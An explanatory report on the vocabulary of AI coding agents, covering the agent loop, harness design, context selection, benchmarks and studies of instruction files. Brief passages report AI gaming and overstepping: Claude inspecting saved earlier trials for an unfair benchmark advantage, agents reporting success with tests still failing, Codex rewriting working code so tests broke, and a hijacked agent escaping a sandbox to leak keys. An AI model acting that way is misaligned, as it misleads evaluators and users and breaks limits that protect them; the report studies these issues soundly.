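# Prompts, harnesses and loops: whether the new vocabulary of AI agents marks technical progress

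## What an AI agent is made of

Prompt engineering, context engineering, harness engineering and loop engineering are successive names that software developers have given to the work of getting language models to do useful jobs. All four now come up mostly in connection with AI agents. An agent is a language model together with software that lets it act, see the result and act again. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, opens a program's files, changes them and runs the result, while a chatbot answers questions about the program.

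A model on its own does much less than an agent. Grootendorst (2026), in *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*, calls it a "text-in -> text-out machine". In Willison's example from *How coding agents work*, a model given the phrase "the cat sat on the" will almost certainly return "mat". The model processes text as tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of one. Willison's phrase becomes six tokens, starting with 3086 and 9059. Providers bill by the token. Every model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output.

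A model keeps nothing between calls, so a chat program has to resend the whole conversation whenever the user adds a message. The model returns text, and no file changes until another program acts on that text.

### One run, from failing test to fix

*How the agent loop works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, contains a small worked example in which a developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts holds program code, and the tests are short programs that check whether the code does what it should.

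The surrounding software assembles the input before the model receives it. The developer's six words are the smallest part of that input. The software adds general instructions, known as the system prompt, which Willison says can run to hundreds of lines. It also adds a list of tools, which are functions it can run, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), OpenAI's version also includes a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing preferences the user has saved in files, and the name of the folder the user is working in. Everything the model receives in one call is its context.

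On the first call, the model returns a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and its arguments. Here it names Bash, a tool that runs commands, and gives the command "npm test", which runs the project's tests. The software finds this request in the returned text, runs the command itself and records the output, which shows three failures.

**Second call.** The model receives everything from the first call again, plus its own tool call and the record of the three failures. It returns requests to read auth.ts and the test file. The software reads both files and adds their contents to the record.

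On the third call, the model now has the code and the tests in its context, and it returns an edit to auth.ts and a second "npm test". The software writes the change to disk, then runs the tests. All three pass.

**In the fourth call**, the model receives the whole record, including the passing tests, and returns a one-sentence report that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. The report contains no tool call, so the software stops and shows it to the developer.

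The cycle that repeats here (the model returns an action, the software carries it out, the result goes back to the model) is the inner loop. The software that runs it is the harness. Many people also say "scaffold", and some of them mean something slightly different by it. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, define a harness as three procedures. *C* builds the context, *U* carries out the model's action and updates the state of the run, and *T* decides when to stop. Until *T* signals a stop, the harness repeats

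$$\text{context} = C(\text{state}), \quad \text{reply} \sim m(\text{context}), \quad (\text{result}, \text{new state}) \sim U(\text{state}, \text{reply}, \text{task})$$

The state includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. The model, *m*, appears only in the middle term. In the auth.ts run, *C* assembled four contexts, *U* ran the tests twice, read two files and made one edit, and *T* ended the run after the fourth reply. The wavy sign means the model's reply is drawn from a range of possible replies, so a second run of the same job could go differently.

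The stopping rule, *T*, is crude in this example. The harness stops when a reply contains no tool call. A developer can also cap the number of tool-using cycles or the spending, though Anthropic sets neither cap by default. A cap of two cycles would have ended this run before the edit. None of these rules checks whether the job is done. If the model had replied "all fixed" at the second call, the harness would have stopped there under the basic rule, with three tests still failing.

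*C* involves choices too. The record grows with every cycle, and since providers charge for input as well as output, later calls tend to cost more than earlier ones. A long run can also fill the context window, so Codex replaces the record with a shorter version once it passes a set length, and Claude Code does much the same. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost when this happens, and advises keeping lasting rules in a separate file that the harness loads at the start of each session.

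As for *U*, a harness that runs any command the model returns can do damage. One precaution is to ask a person first. If the person refuses, the model receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, and the loop continues. Another precaution is a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut requests for approval by 84% in Anthropic's own use. Anthropic explains that an effective sandbox needs both limits, because a hijacked agent could send out secret keys if the network were open, or escape the sandbox and reach the network if the files were open. The Codex sandbox covers only the command tool that OpenAI supplies, so tools that users connect from elsewhere need their own protection.

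The trace helps distinguish the terms from the opening. Prompt engineering deals with the instructions, both the six words and the standing text before them. (Willison and Bolin use "prompt" for the entire input, but this report uses the narrower sense to distinguish it from context.) Context engineering deals with everything the model receives at each of the four calls. Harness engineering deals with the software that assembles those contexts, runs the commands and ends the run. Loop engineering mostly concerns an outer loop, a program that starts and checks whole runs like this one without a person typing each request.

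A basic harness doesn't take much code. Willison says a simple tool loop takes a few dozen lines, but that a good one is much more work. The core of mini-swe-agent, a harness from a team at Princeton and Stanford, is about 100 lines of Python with a single tool, the command line. Grootendorst's teaching harness has about 600 lines. Commercial harnesses are far larger because they also handle permissions, memory across sessions and connections to other services.

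### Benchmarks and pass rates

A benchmark measures agents on a fixed set of tasks like the auth.ts repair, each with a check that decides whether the agent succeeded. The widely used SWE-bench Verified consists of reported problems from public Python projects. An agent passes a task if its change fixes the failing tests without breaking any that worked before, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work at the command line, from configuring systems to training models. It has 89 tasks, and *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four components for each: a written instruction, a container (a sealed software environment where the agent works), tests that check the result, and a reference solution that shows one valid way to do the task.

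The check uses the state of the environment after the run, not the agent's closing message. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the run passes only if the reservation exists in the database. A benchmark could hardly work otherwise, because the stopping rule does not guarantee that the job is done when the run ends.

An agent's pass rate is the share of tasks it solves. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), an agent solved 21 of 36 tasks drawn from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a pass rate of 58.33%. Each of the 36 tasks accounts for 2.8 percentage points, so two agents whose pass rates are that far apart differ by one solved task. On the full set of 89 tasks, each task accounts for 1.1 points.

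Because replies vary from run to run, testers usually give an agent several trials at each task, each in a clean environment so that earlier trials don't affect later ones. In some internal tests, Anthropic's staff found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the saved history of earlier trials. A pass rate is also a poor measure of consistency. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

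Leaderboards mostly list an agent's score next to the name of a model. But the model returns text, while the harness chooses the context, interprets the tool calls, deals with errors and decides when to stop. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, therefore argue that the score depends on both. In one of their examples, from another set of coding tasks called SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. This one comparison doesn't show how typical such a gap is, but it does show that a model's score is incomplete without the name of the harness. The paper that reports the 58.33% above names both the model, GPT-5.5, and the harness, Terminus 2, which comes with the benchmark.

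Even a complete statement depends on sound tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" when the listed answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. It is unclear how much of the 53-point gain came from the harness, because the graders and tasks changed at the same time.

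### New techniques or new labels

The word "agent" is far older than language models, but the vocabulary for an agent's parts is still growing. Hugging Face wrote a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), because, it says, some terms get new names and others are everywhere for a few months and then disappear. Even "turn" has no settled meaning. Anthropic uses it for each round trip between model and tools, and counts four in the auth.ts run, including the final reply. Bolin uses it for everything between the user's message and the final reply, which would make the same run one turn.

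One way to read this growth is as a progression in which each approach addresses a limit of the one before. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe it this way in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design. A well-written prompt settles how to ask but cannot supply missing knowledge. Context engineering supplies that knowledge but cannot detect when a step has gone wrong. Harness engineering adds checks and ways to recover from errors. Guo and colleagues use this progression to organize the field and do not claim that it marks strict periods, since all the approaches remain in use.

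The other reading is that old practices are getting new labels. In GitHub's *Decoding the new AI lingo*, Cassidy Williams, who directs developer advocacy at the company, says that some of the new words describe useful patterns, while others are "fancy names on top of things that already exist". The question here is which words belong in which group. A team that gets this wrong may pay for something it already has or miss a real improvement.

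Four tests, devised for this report and not established in the field, help sort the terms. The examples in the table are invented.

| Test | A pass | A fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the term name something distinct? | "Tool call" separates a request that software will carry out from ordinary text. | A new word covers exactly what developers already call a prompt. |
| Does that thing have a measured effect? | The same model solves 60 of 100 tasks with it and 50 without, over repeated runs. | A company changes model and harness together and credits the harness. |
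| Is the effect worth its cost? | The agent solves ten more tasks in 100 and spending rises by 5%. | The agent solves one more task and the bill triples. |
| Does it last when models change? | The gain appears again with the next model. | The next model solves the same tasks without it. |

A term can do well on one test and badly on another. An old technique under a new name fails the test of distinctness but may still raise pass rates with little effort for years, in which case the technique is worth having even though the label is hype. Conversely, a new technique with a clear effect in a careful experiment can become useless when the next model comes out.

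## Prompt engineering and context engineering

Context engineering is choosing everything a model receives at each call. Prompt engineering, which is writing the model's instructions, is one part of it. People argue about the terms partly because of this overlap.

The auth.ts repair shows the difference. The developer typed "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Prompt engineering might change this to "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts by changing the code, not the tests, and run the whole suite before you report." The new wording rules out editing the tests to make them pass and sets a condition for finishing, but the model still works from the same material. Suppose the fault is in another file, session.ts, which sets how long a login lasts, and the conversation already contains an hour of discussion about page layout. In context engineering, the developer or the harness keeps the request the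 same but loads session.ts, removes the layout discussion and cuts several hundred lines of test output down to the three failures.

The developer writes the request once, but the context has to be chosen again before every call, four times in that short run and perhaps hundreds of times in a long one.

### Early prompting techniques

According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), writing the prompt was the biggest part of early development with language models, when most uses beyond everyday chat were single-call jobs such as sorting or generating a piece of text.

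One technique, few-shot prompting, was to put worked examples in the prompt. Someone sorting customer complaints would include three complaints with their correct labels, then a fourth without one, and the model would follow the pattern and label the fourth. Another technique was to ask for step-by-step reasoning. A model generates each token based on the text before it, so reasoning written before the answer can shape the answer. People also specified an output format, such as a list of names and values, so that an ordinary program could read the reply.

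Prompt engineering is no longer a specialism. Recent models such as GPT-5.2 reason before answering without being asked to. Software can enforce an output format. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), for example, restricted the output of Claude models to a set list of codes. Worked examples have lasted best. Anthropic still strongly advises them, though it suspects that the exact formatting of a prompt matters less as models improve. It was also not always clear why a given prompt worked. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2022 in which irrelevant prompts could do as well as relevant ones.

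### The job title

In 2023 prompt engineering also looked like a career. Fortune (2025) describes the promise of a $200,000 salary with no coding required, and Salesforce Ben, a trade site, mentions offers as high as $375,000, with Anthropic among the advertisers. People Matters, citing the Wall Street Journal's report of data from the job site Indeed, says searches for the role rose from two per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then later settled at about 20 to 30.

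Those figures measure job seekers' interest rather than the number of jobs. The evidence on employers' demand is thinner but points the same way. Hannah Calhoon, Indeed's vice-president for AI, described postings for the role as minimal by 2025. Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold* reports that a Microsoft-commissioned survey asked 31,000 workers in 31 countries which new roles their companies were considering, and prompt engineer came second from the bottom.

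In Entrepreneur's *AI Just Took Over the Hottest Job…in AI*, Jared Spataro, a marketing chief at Microsoft, explained prompt engineering's decline by saying that newer models ask follow-up questions, so users no longer need a perfect prompt. Microsoft sells such tools. Allison Shrivastava, an economist at Indeed, offered a plainer explanation, telling Fortune that prompting is a useful skill but "not an entire title". According to TechSpot, Shrivastava also observed that employers usually include it in jobs such as machine learning engineer. On this account, prompt engineering was never much of a profession, and the skill became part of other jobs as interest in it collapsed.

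### How the second term caught on

Around 19 June 2025, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, posted that he preferred the term "context engineering" to "prompt engineering". He described the skill as giving a model everything it would need for the task to be plausibly solvable. Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, endorsed the term on 25 June, according to the dates in Moda Labs' *Context Engineering*. He called the work a "delicate art and science" and said it involves task descriptions, examples, retrieved data, tools, history and compressing that history.

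Two days later the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explained why the new term might last. He had defended "prompt engineering" in the hope that it would convey how hard it is to build reliable prompts, but most people who met the phrase guessed at its meaning and took it for "a laughably pretentious term for typing things into a chatbot". He concluded that the definition people infer from a term is the one that sticks. A newcomer's guess at the meaning of "context engineering" will probably be close to the intended one.

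In Conffab's *Why “Context Engineering” Matters*, the speaker Drew Breunig quotes a commenter who predicted the term would last a month, and others who called it more marketing. The term lasted longer than that, and Anthropic adopted it that September with a definition close to Karpathy's: strategies for choosing and maintaining the best set of tokens for the model, including those from outside the prompt. Anthropic presents this as the natural progression of prompt engineering. Breunig's bolder prediction, that having the term would speed up the field, is much harder to check.

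### Choosing what the model sees

Anthropic's staff advise giving a model the smallest set of useful tokens that will do the job, rather than having the harness load everything, because models recall information less accurately as the context grows. They call this context rot and report it in all models, though the decline is more gradual in some.

Their explanation begins with the transformer, the design behind current language models, in which every token can attend to every other. A context of *n* tokens therefore has *n*² pairwise relationships:

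$$n = 10{,}000 \Rightarrow n^2 = 10^8, \qquad n = 100{,}000 \Rightarrow n^2 = 10^{10}$$

A text ten times as long has about a hundred times as many pairs of tokens, and Anthropic argues that this spreads the model's attention more thinly. Models are also trained on fewer long texts than short ones. These factors make a decline in performance on long texts plausible, but they don't predict its size for any particular model. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also cites earlier research in which models often underused material from the middle of a long prompt.

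Selection is the most direct response. It applies to tools as much as to files, since every tool description takes up room and overlapping tools force the agent to choose between them. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if a human engineer can't say which tool fits a situation, an agent won't do better. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tests selection with skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent can load when it needs them. In one setting, the agent was told to load the skills curated for the benchmark. In another, it chose which skills to load. In a harder one, it also had to tell the curated skills from distracting ones from a collection of 34,000. Pass rates dropped substantially from each setting to the next, even though the right skills were available in all three.

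Retrieval adds material to the context when a task needs it. Many applications search a prepared index before calling the model and add the closest matches to the prompt. Agents increasingly hold only file names, links or saved queries, and open what they need during the run. Claude Code combines approaches by loading the project's instruction file at the start and having the model search for everything else as it works. Searching during the run is slower and can fill the context with unhelpful results, but it avoids relying on an out-of-date index.

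Compression replaces the history of a long run with a shorter record. In Claude Code, this record consists of the model's own summary and the five most recently opened files. The summary should keep design decisions and unresolved bugs and leave out repetitive tool output. Deciding what to drop is hard because a detail can turn out to matter only after it is gone. Anthropic therefore advises developers to tune the summarizing instructions to capture everything relevant first, and only then to trim. A milder version deletes old tool results and keeps the rest of the conversation unchanged.

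An agent can also keep notes in a file outside the context and read them back later. In Anthropic's example, Claude plays a Pokémon game over thousands of steps and records maps, training totals and which attacks worked. After each context reset, it reads the notes and continues playing. A main agent can also give part of the work to a second agent that starts with an empty context. The second agent may use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return a summary of one or two thousand.

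### Do instruction files help?

The most widely studied piece of context is the project's instruction file, named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It usually gives build commands, coding conventions and an overview of the code. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* finds at least one such file in 6,006 of 22,854 popular, active repositories (26.3%).

Several teams have run agents on the same tasks with and without a repository instruction file such as AGENTS.md. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured time and tokens. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured pass rates and cost, and Khatri repeated the comparison on newer models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested rule files collected from GitHub. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) tested whether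 revising a file after observed failures improves it.

| Study | Tasks | Models | Change with a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues | 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories | GPT-5.2-Codex | Median run time down 28.6%, median output tokens down 16.6%; no full test of correctness |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 438 tasks, 138 of them from repositories with developers' own files | Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Mini, Qwen3-30B-Coder | Model-written files: pass rate down 0.5 and 2 points on the two task sets, cost up 20% and 23%. Developers' files: up 2.4 points, cost up by as much as 19%. No pass-rate change significant |
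| Khatri | 17 tasks from 3 repositories, 15 of them for Sonnet | Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 | Full file always loaded: up 2 points for Sonnet, down 2 for GPT-5.5, neither significant; no significant change in tool calls |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | 58 borderline tasks | Opus 4.6 | Up 6.9 to 13.8 points; no single comparison significant |
| Shepard and Albrecht | 500 tasks, four trials | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | From 25.5% to 28.3% with a basic file and 33.0% with a refined one |

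Gloaguen and colleagues provide the best general test, and they found that the files raise costs without reliably helping agents solve more tasks. (Some later papers quote a loss of about 3% from this study; the revised version gives the smaller figures above.) The agents did take the files into account. They used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. But the files didn't lead agents sooner to the code that needed changing, even though most of them contained an overview for that purpose.

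Including more kinds of instruction doesn't solve this either. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had two models rebuild five small Python libraries from instruction files alone, trying all 31 combinations of five kinds of content. Including all five kinds did not reliably improve the code. They did not test the models without a file, so the experiment cannot show whether having one helps.

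The studies measured different things, which is why their findings on cost look contradictory. Lulla and colleagues used changes of at most 100 lines and kept only files with substantial project information. Their agent finished sooner and wrote less, but its median total token count, most of it input, rose by about 1%. Khatri's results suggest how a file can save time. One project's file included a warning that its full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file loaded, Claude ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. This analysis was done after the fact on five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving. Still, such a warning could plausibly save enough time to justify its tokens, unlike a description of the folders.

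According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a null result may reflect a small average effect, gains and losses that cancel out, or an experiment too weak to detect the difference. Khatri acknowledges that the study's experiment was weak. It had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point increase in the pass rate from the files, and detecting a 10-point increase reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri also examined the near misses and found mistakes in design and wiring, which no fact in a project guide would have prevented.

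Chance could account for most of the apparent gain that Zhang, Wang and colleagues report from giving a model rules. Rules drawn at random did as well as expert ones, at 63.8% against 50% without rules, and rules from the wrong programming field helped too. The researchers suggest that the mere presence of instructions makes the model more careful. But in their second experiment, the model scored 60.3% without rules on 58 tasks, only 3.5 points below the score with random rules. As evidence, the researchers note that all seven rule sets beat the 50% baseline, but all seven were measured against that same low score.

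Shepard and Albrecht have the clearest positive result. In their procedure, a model invents ten small bugs in a repository, tries to fix each one using the current file, judges the attempts and revises the file. This repeats for three to five rounds, and the finished file has at most 3,000 characters. The file raised the share of tasks on which the agent produced a gradable patch by 14.5 percentage points compared with no file, but the share of those patches that were correct stayed near 59%. The model was small and had a short context of 16,000 tokens, so a stronger agent may have less to gain.

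Specific, tested material also does best in research on skills. *SkillsBench* (2026) finds that curated skills raise pass rates by 18 to 25 points across three agent set-ups. When the agents wrote their own skills beforehand, pass rates fell 8 to 12 points below those of agents with no skills. Added context can therefore help a great deal, but a model's own summary of material it could have looked up is unlikely to.

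### A new name for good prompting?

Prompt engineering passes the test of distinctness because writing instructions for a model in ordinary language is different from writing code, even if the work never needed its own job title.

It also has a measured effect. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects with outdated instruction files. A file might, for example, prescribe one way of reporting messages while all the code used another. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project, and they followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

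Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code where it conflicted with the project's outdated files and to report the conflict. They left the projects and the outdated files unchanged. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the share of runs that passed all tests rose from 89.4% to 100%. The improvement came from an instruction that addressed the specific problem, though adding it could also be called context engineering because the harness loads the sentence automatically.

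Context engineering is harder to defend as distinct from prompt engineering. Karpathy's list opens with task descriptions and examples, which are staples of prompt engineering. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents*, on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, concedes that for coding the practice mostly amounts to text files containing prompts. Retrieval for language models dates from 2020, five years before the term "context engineering". Willison, who welcomed the new term, had wanted "prompt engineering" to cover the same work.

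The critics are right about the techniques, but wrong if they mean that better phrasing could replace them. Rewording "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" doesn't give the model the contents of session.ts. Someone must add the file, or the agent must find it with a search tool, and in a long run someone must also decide what to discard. Where text appears in the input may matter too. Xu and Wu say the agents follow outdated files because those files arrive as instructions and the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to rank lower, but they didn't swap the two to check.

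Whether context engineering passes the test depends on what "prompt" originally meant. For anyone who used the word for the whole input, as Willison does, context engineering is a new label. Most people used "prompt" more narrowly, and in that sense context engineering names a separate set of decisions and so passes the test, although it brought no new technique. The harness handles much of this decision-making, and work on it soon got its own name, harness engineering.

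Context engineering covers techniques whose measured effects vary too much for a single verdict. Curated skills clearly improve results, and so do refined instruction files, at least for one small model. General project overviews, the kind that tools generate automatically, have not been shown to help. Anthropic's guide describes compression and note-taking with examples but gives no measurements.

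## Harness and scaffold

Programmers used the word "harness" long before language models existed. A test harness is code that runs another program on prepared inputs and records whether the outputs are right. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the word for the evaluation harness, the program that runs a benchmark and scores the results. The harness in the auth.ts run is an agent harness, which wraps a model so that it can act. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, distinguishes this from an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent to test it.

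Anthropic was using the second sense by November 2025, when it published advice on harnesses for agents that work across many sessions. OpenAI's engineers used it too. On 23 January 2026 Bolin wrote of "our agent (or “harness”)". On 4 February, in *Unlocking the Codex harness*, Chen (2026) dropped the quotation marks and used the word to mean "the agent loop and logic" that every version of Codex shares.

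The phrase "harness engineering" followed a day later in *My AI Adoption Journey* (Hashimoto, 2026), a programmer's account of his own routine. Hashimoto used it for the habit of changing something whenever an agent makes a mistake, so that the agent never makes that mistake again. For simple errors, such as running the wrong command, he adds a line to AGENTS.md. For others he writes a program, such as a script that takes screenshots or runs a selection of the tests. He didn't know of an accepted term and offered to switch if one existed. The post defines harness engineering and makes it the fifth of six steps, so Barbaste and colleagues understate its role when they say that Hashimoto used the phrase "in passing".

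*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), published by OpenAI on 11 February, describes a software product whose code Codex had written entirely. The article never defines "harness". Its text uses the word once, for "evaluation harnesses" in a list of things the agents produced, and otherwise prefers "scaffolding". *Harness Engineering* (Böckeler, 2026), a memo of 17 February on Martin Fowler's website, suggests that OpenAI's title may have been an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto. The dates are consistent with this but don't prove it. Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, liked the new term but expected someone to apply it soon to a code reviewer made of a single prompt.

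### Rival definitions

Anthropic uses "harness" and "scaffold" to mean the same thing, the software that lets a model act as an agent. Its guide to evaluating agents uses the phrase "harness (or scaffold)", and its documentation, which Hugging Face quotes, describes Claude Code as "the agentic harness around Claude".

Hugging Face separates the two. The scaffold is what the model works from, including its instructions, its tool descriptions and the format of its replies. The harness calls the model, handles the tool calls and decides when to stop. In the auth.ts run, the description of the Bash tool would be scaffold and the code that ran "npm test" would be harness. The distinction is most useful in training, where engineers may need to change one and hold the other fixed. It isn't a clean distinction, though, because the glossary lists context management under scaffolding but in another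 entry describes the harness as managing the context throughout the run. Barbaste and colleagues mostly treat the words as synonyms. Where they do distinguish them, the scaffold is the structural code, including the loop that Hugging Face assigns to the harness, and the harness is the finished product that contains that code.

OpenAI has no single definition of a harness. Bolin and Chen use the word for the program that runs the loop, and Chen also includes saved conversations, settings, login and sandboxed tools. Willison (2026) reports that Gabriel Chua, who works with developers at OpenAI, defines the harness as "the collection of instructions and tools", which is close to Hugging Face's scaffold. Lopopolo's article implies the broadest meaning, since under that title it mostly describes parts of the project the agent works on: its documentation, tests, logs and linters (programs that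 check code against rules).

Böckeler's longer article of April, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), covers both the program and the project. It starts from the popular formula "Agent = Model + Harness", which Böckeler considers too broad to be useful, and splits the harness in two. The agent's maker builds the inner part, such as the system prompt and the method of searching code. The user adds an outer part, made up of guides that steer the agent before it acts and sensors that report on what it did so that it can correct itself.

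Five hard cases show where the definitions part. None of the writers goes through all five, so several entries are inferences from their wording.

| Case | Anthropic | Hugging Face | Lopopolo (implied) | Böckeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository instruction file | Unclear: the harness loads it, but it belongs to the project | Scaffold | Included | User's part, as a guide |
| Sandbox | Included | Probably harness, as a guardrail | Not discussed, though each change gets an isolated copy of the product | Maker's part if built in, user's part if added |
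| Project's test suite | Excluded: the harness only runs it | Excluded: part of the agent's environment | Included | User's part, as a sensor |
| Human reviewer | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded: people build the harness and turn review comments into rules | Both: a person steers the harness from outside, but human review is also listed as a sensor |
| Benchmark's grader | Excluded: part of the evaluation harness | Excluded: part of the evaluation harness | Only if the team keeps it in the repository | Excluded, unless the agent receives the verdict and can act on it |

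The three procedures from *MedicalHarness* give a sharper test of what belongs to the harness. A component belongs if it builds the context, carries out an action or decides when to stop. An instruction file is material for the context and a test suite is something the harness runs, so both fall outside. A sandbox falls inside because it governs how actions take place. A component's role in the run matters more than its type. A person who reviews the finished change is outside the harness, but an approval step that waits for a person before each command is inside it. Likewise, a test suite becomes part of the stopping rule if the harness doesn't let a run end while tests fail.

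### What a harness does

Barbaste and colleagues read roughly four million lines of code from eleven systems, including Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe and open-source agents such as OpenHands, Aider and mini-swe-agent. One system, OpenClaw, is a messaging assistant that passes coding work to other agents. The researchers divide a harness into seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, safety, coordination of several agents, and ways for users to add features. They ran no benchmarks, so the study shows how these systems work but not which design works best.

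Editing a file shows how much a single tool can involve. The model has to specify the passage to change, and it may quote that passage slightly wrong, for example by writing two spaces where the file has a tab. Claude Code requires an exact match that occurs only once in the file, and otherwise returns an error. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, tries nine ways of matching, from exact to loose, and suggests the closest lines if they all fail. Gemini CLI also loosens its matching step by step, and as a last resort uses a model to repair the failed edit. Loose matching can save a cycle, but it risks changing the wrong passage.

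A tool's error message becomes part of the model's next input, so its wording matters as much as a prompt's. "Edit failed" gives the model little information, while "this text occurs three times; include more of the surrounding code" explains the problem and how to fix it. For this reason, Lopopolo's team included instructions for fixing each violation in the messages of its custom linters.

Context management has become fairly uniform. Seven of the eleven systems, including Codex and Claude Code, compress a long history automatically, while mini-swe-agent never does. Gemini CLI compresses at half the model's limit, whereas Claude Code does so within about 13,000 tokens of the usable maximum. Hermes closes the old session and opens a new one linked to it, so the full record remains searchable.

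The order of the context affects cost as well. Bolin explains that a provider can reuse its earlier computation only if the new input begins with exactly the same text as the last one. Suppose a run makes *k* calls and each adds *n* tokens. Without reuse, the model processes

$$n + 2n + \dots + kn = \frac{n\,k(k+1)}{2}$$

tokens of input. With 100 calls and 1,000 tokens added each time, that comes to 5.05 million, although only 100,000 of them are new. Codex therefore avoids altering earlier messages. If the working folder changes during a run, the harness appends a new message about it and leaves the old one alone. An early version of Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order, and this small bug was enough to prevent reuse.

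Calls to a model also fail for ordinary reasons, such as an overloaded server. OpenCode, an open-source agent, retries them with longer and longer waits. If the context is too long, the same call would fail again, so OpenCode compresses the history first. A reply cut off at the length limit is more dangerous, because a tool call in it may look complete when it isn't. For example, a command to delete a subfolder could lose the end of its path and delete the parent folder instead. Pi, a deliberately small harness, runs none of the tool calls in such a reply.

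Limits keep a run from going on indefinitely. Codex's command tool accepts a time limit for each command, so one frozen test needn't delay the whole job. Gemini CLI allows 100 turns by default. Hermes allows 90 cycles, then gives the model one last call to summarise its work. Pi has no cap, and OpenCode sets none by default. A cap can stop a run that is making slow progress as well as one that is repeating itself, so some harnesses also check for loops. Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls. After three, OpenCode asks the user what to do. Hermes warns the model after two identical failures and can halt after eight, though halting is off by default. Barbaste and colleagues found no automatic check for repetition in Claude Code, Codex or Pi.

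Most of the eleven systems still end a run as the auth.ts harness did, when the model stops requesting tools. Aider also checks for coding errors and failed tests after each round of edits, and sends any problems back to the model up to three times. Hermes checks at the end of a run, and continues it if the model has changed code and then reports success without fresh evidence that the code works. In the auth.ts example, this would catch a model that edited the file and skipped the second "npm test", but not one that replied "all fixed" before editing anything, because the check applies only when code has changed.

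Harnesses differ most in their permissions. OpenCode allows nearly everything inside the project folder and asks before a command reaches outside it or reads a file that usually holds passwords. Codex can pass a proposed command to a separate model session for review, and treats a late or garbled verdict as a refusal. Hermes lets users switch off approvals, but even then it blocks a dozen kinds of destructive command, such as wiping a disk. Codex and Gemini CLI can also have the operating system restrict what a command can reach, and Claude Code offers this as an option. Pi has no such sandbox on principle because, according to its documentation, a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

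OpenCode's description of its editing tool includes a warning that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues looked for code that enforces this and found none. The model may well read the file first, but nothing stops the edit if it doesn't. Code can block an edit, which a prompt can't do. Harness engineering, in the narrow sense of building the program around the model, therefore passes the test of distinctness more easily than context engineering does.

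### What the eleven systems share

All eleven run some version of the same inner loop. None builds that loop on a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain, a library of ready-made parts. They also don't search code with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let a program find passages with similar meanings. They rely mainly on plain text search, file names and instruction files.

Barbaste and colleagues offer a reason for each absence. Frameworks can hide the exact prompt, which makes faults harder to trace, and an index of embeddings goes out of date whenever the code changes. Both explanations are plausible, but reading source code cannot confirm them, and the researchers did not compare an agent with embeddings to one without.

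Other similarities come from copying. Codex uses Claude Code's names for its hooks, the points in a run where a user's own scripts can step in, and it can import Claude Code's saved sessions. Comments in the Hermes code credit OpenCode for the method Hermes uses to match edits. Barbaste and colleagues document this borrowing, but they also treat the spread of one design, in which a main agent hands work to others, as strong evidence that separate teams arrived at the same answer. The borrowing weakens that inference, since a feature may be popular because it is good or simply because Claude Code had it first.

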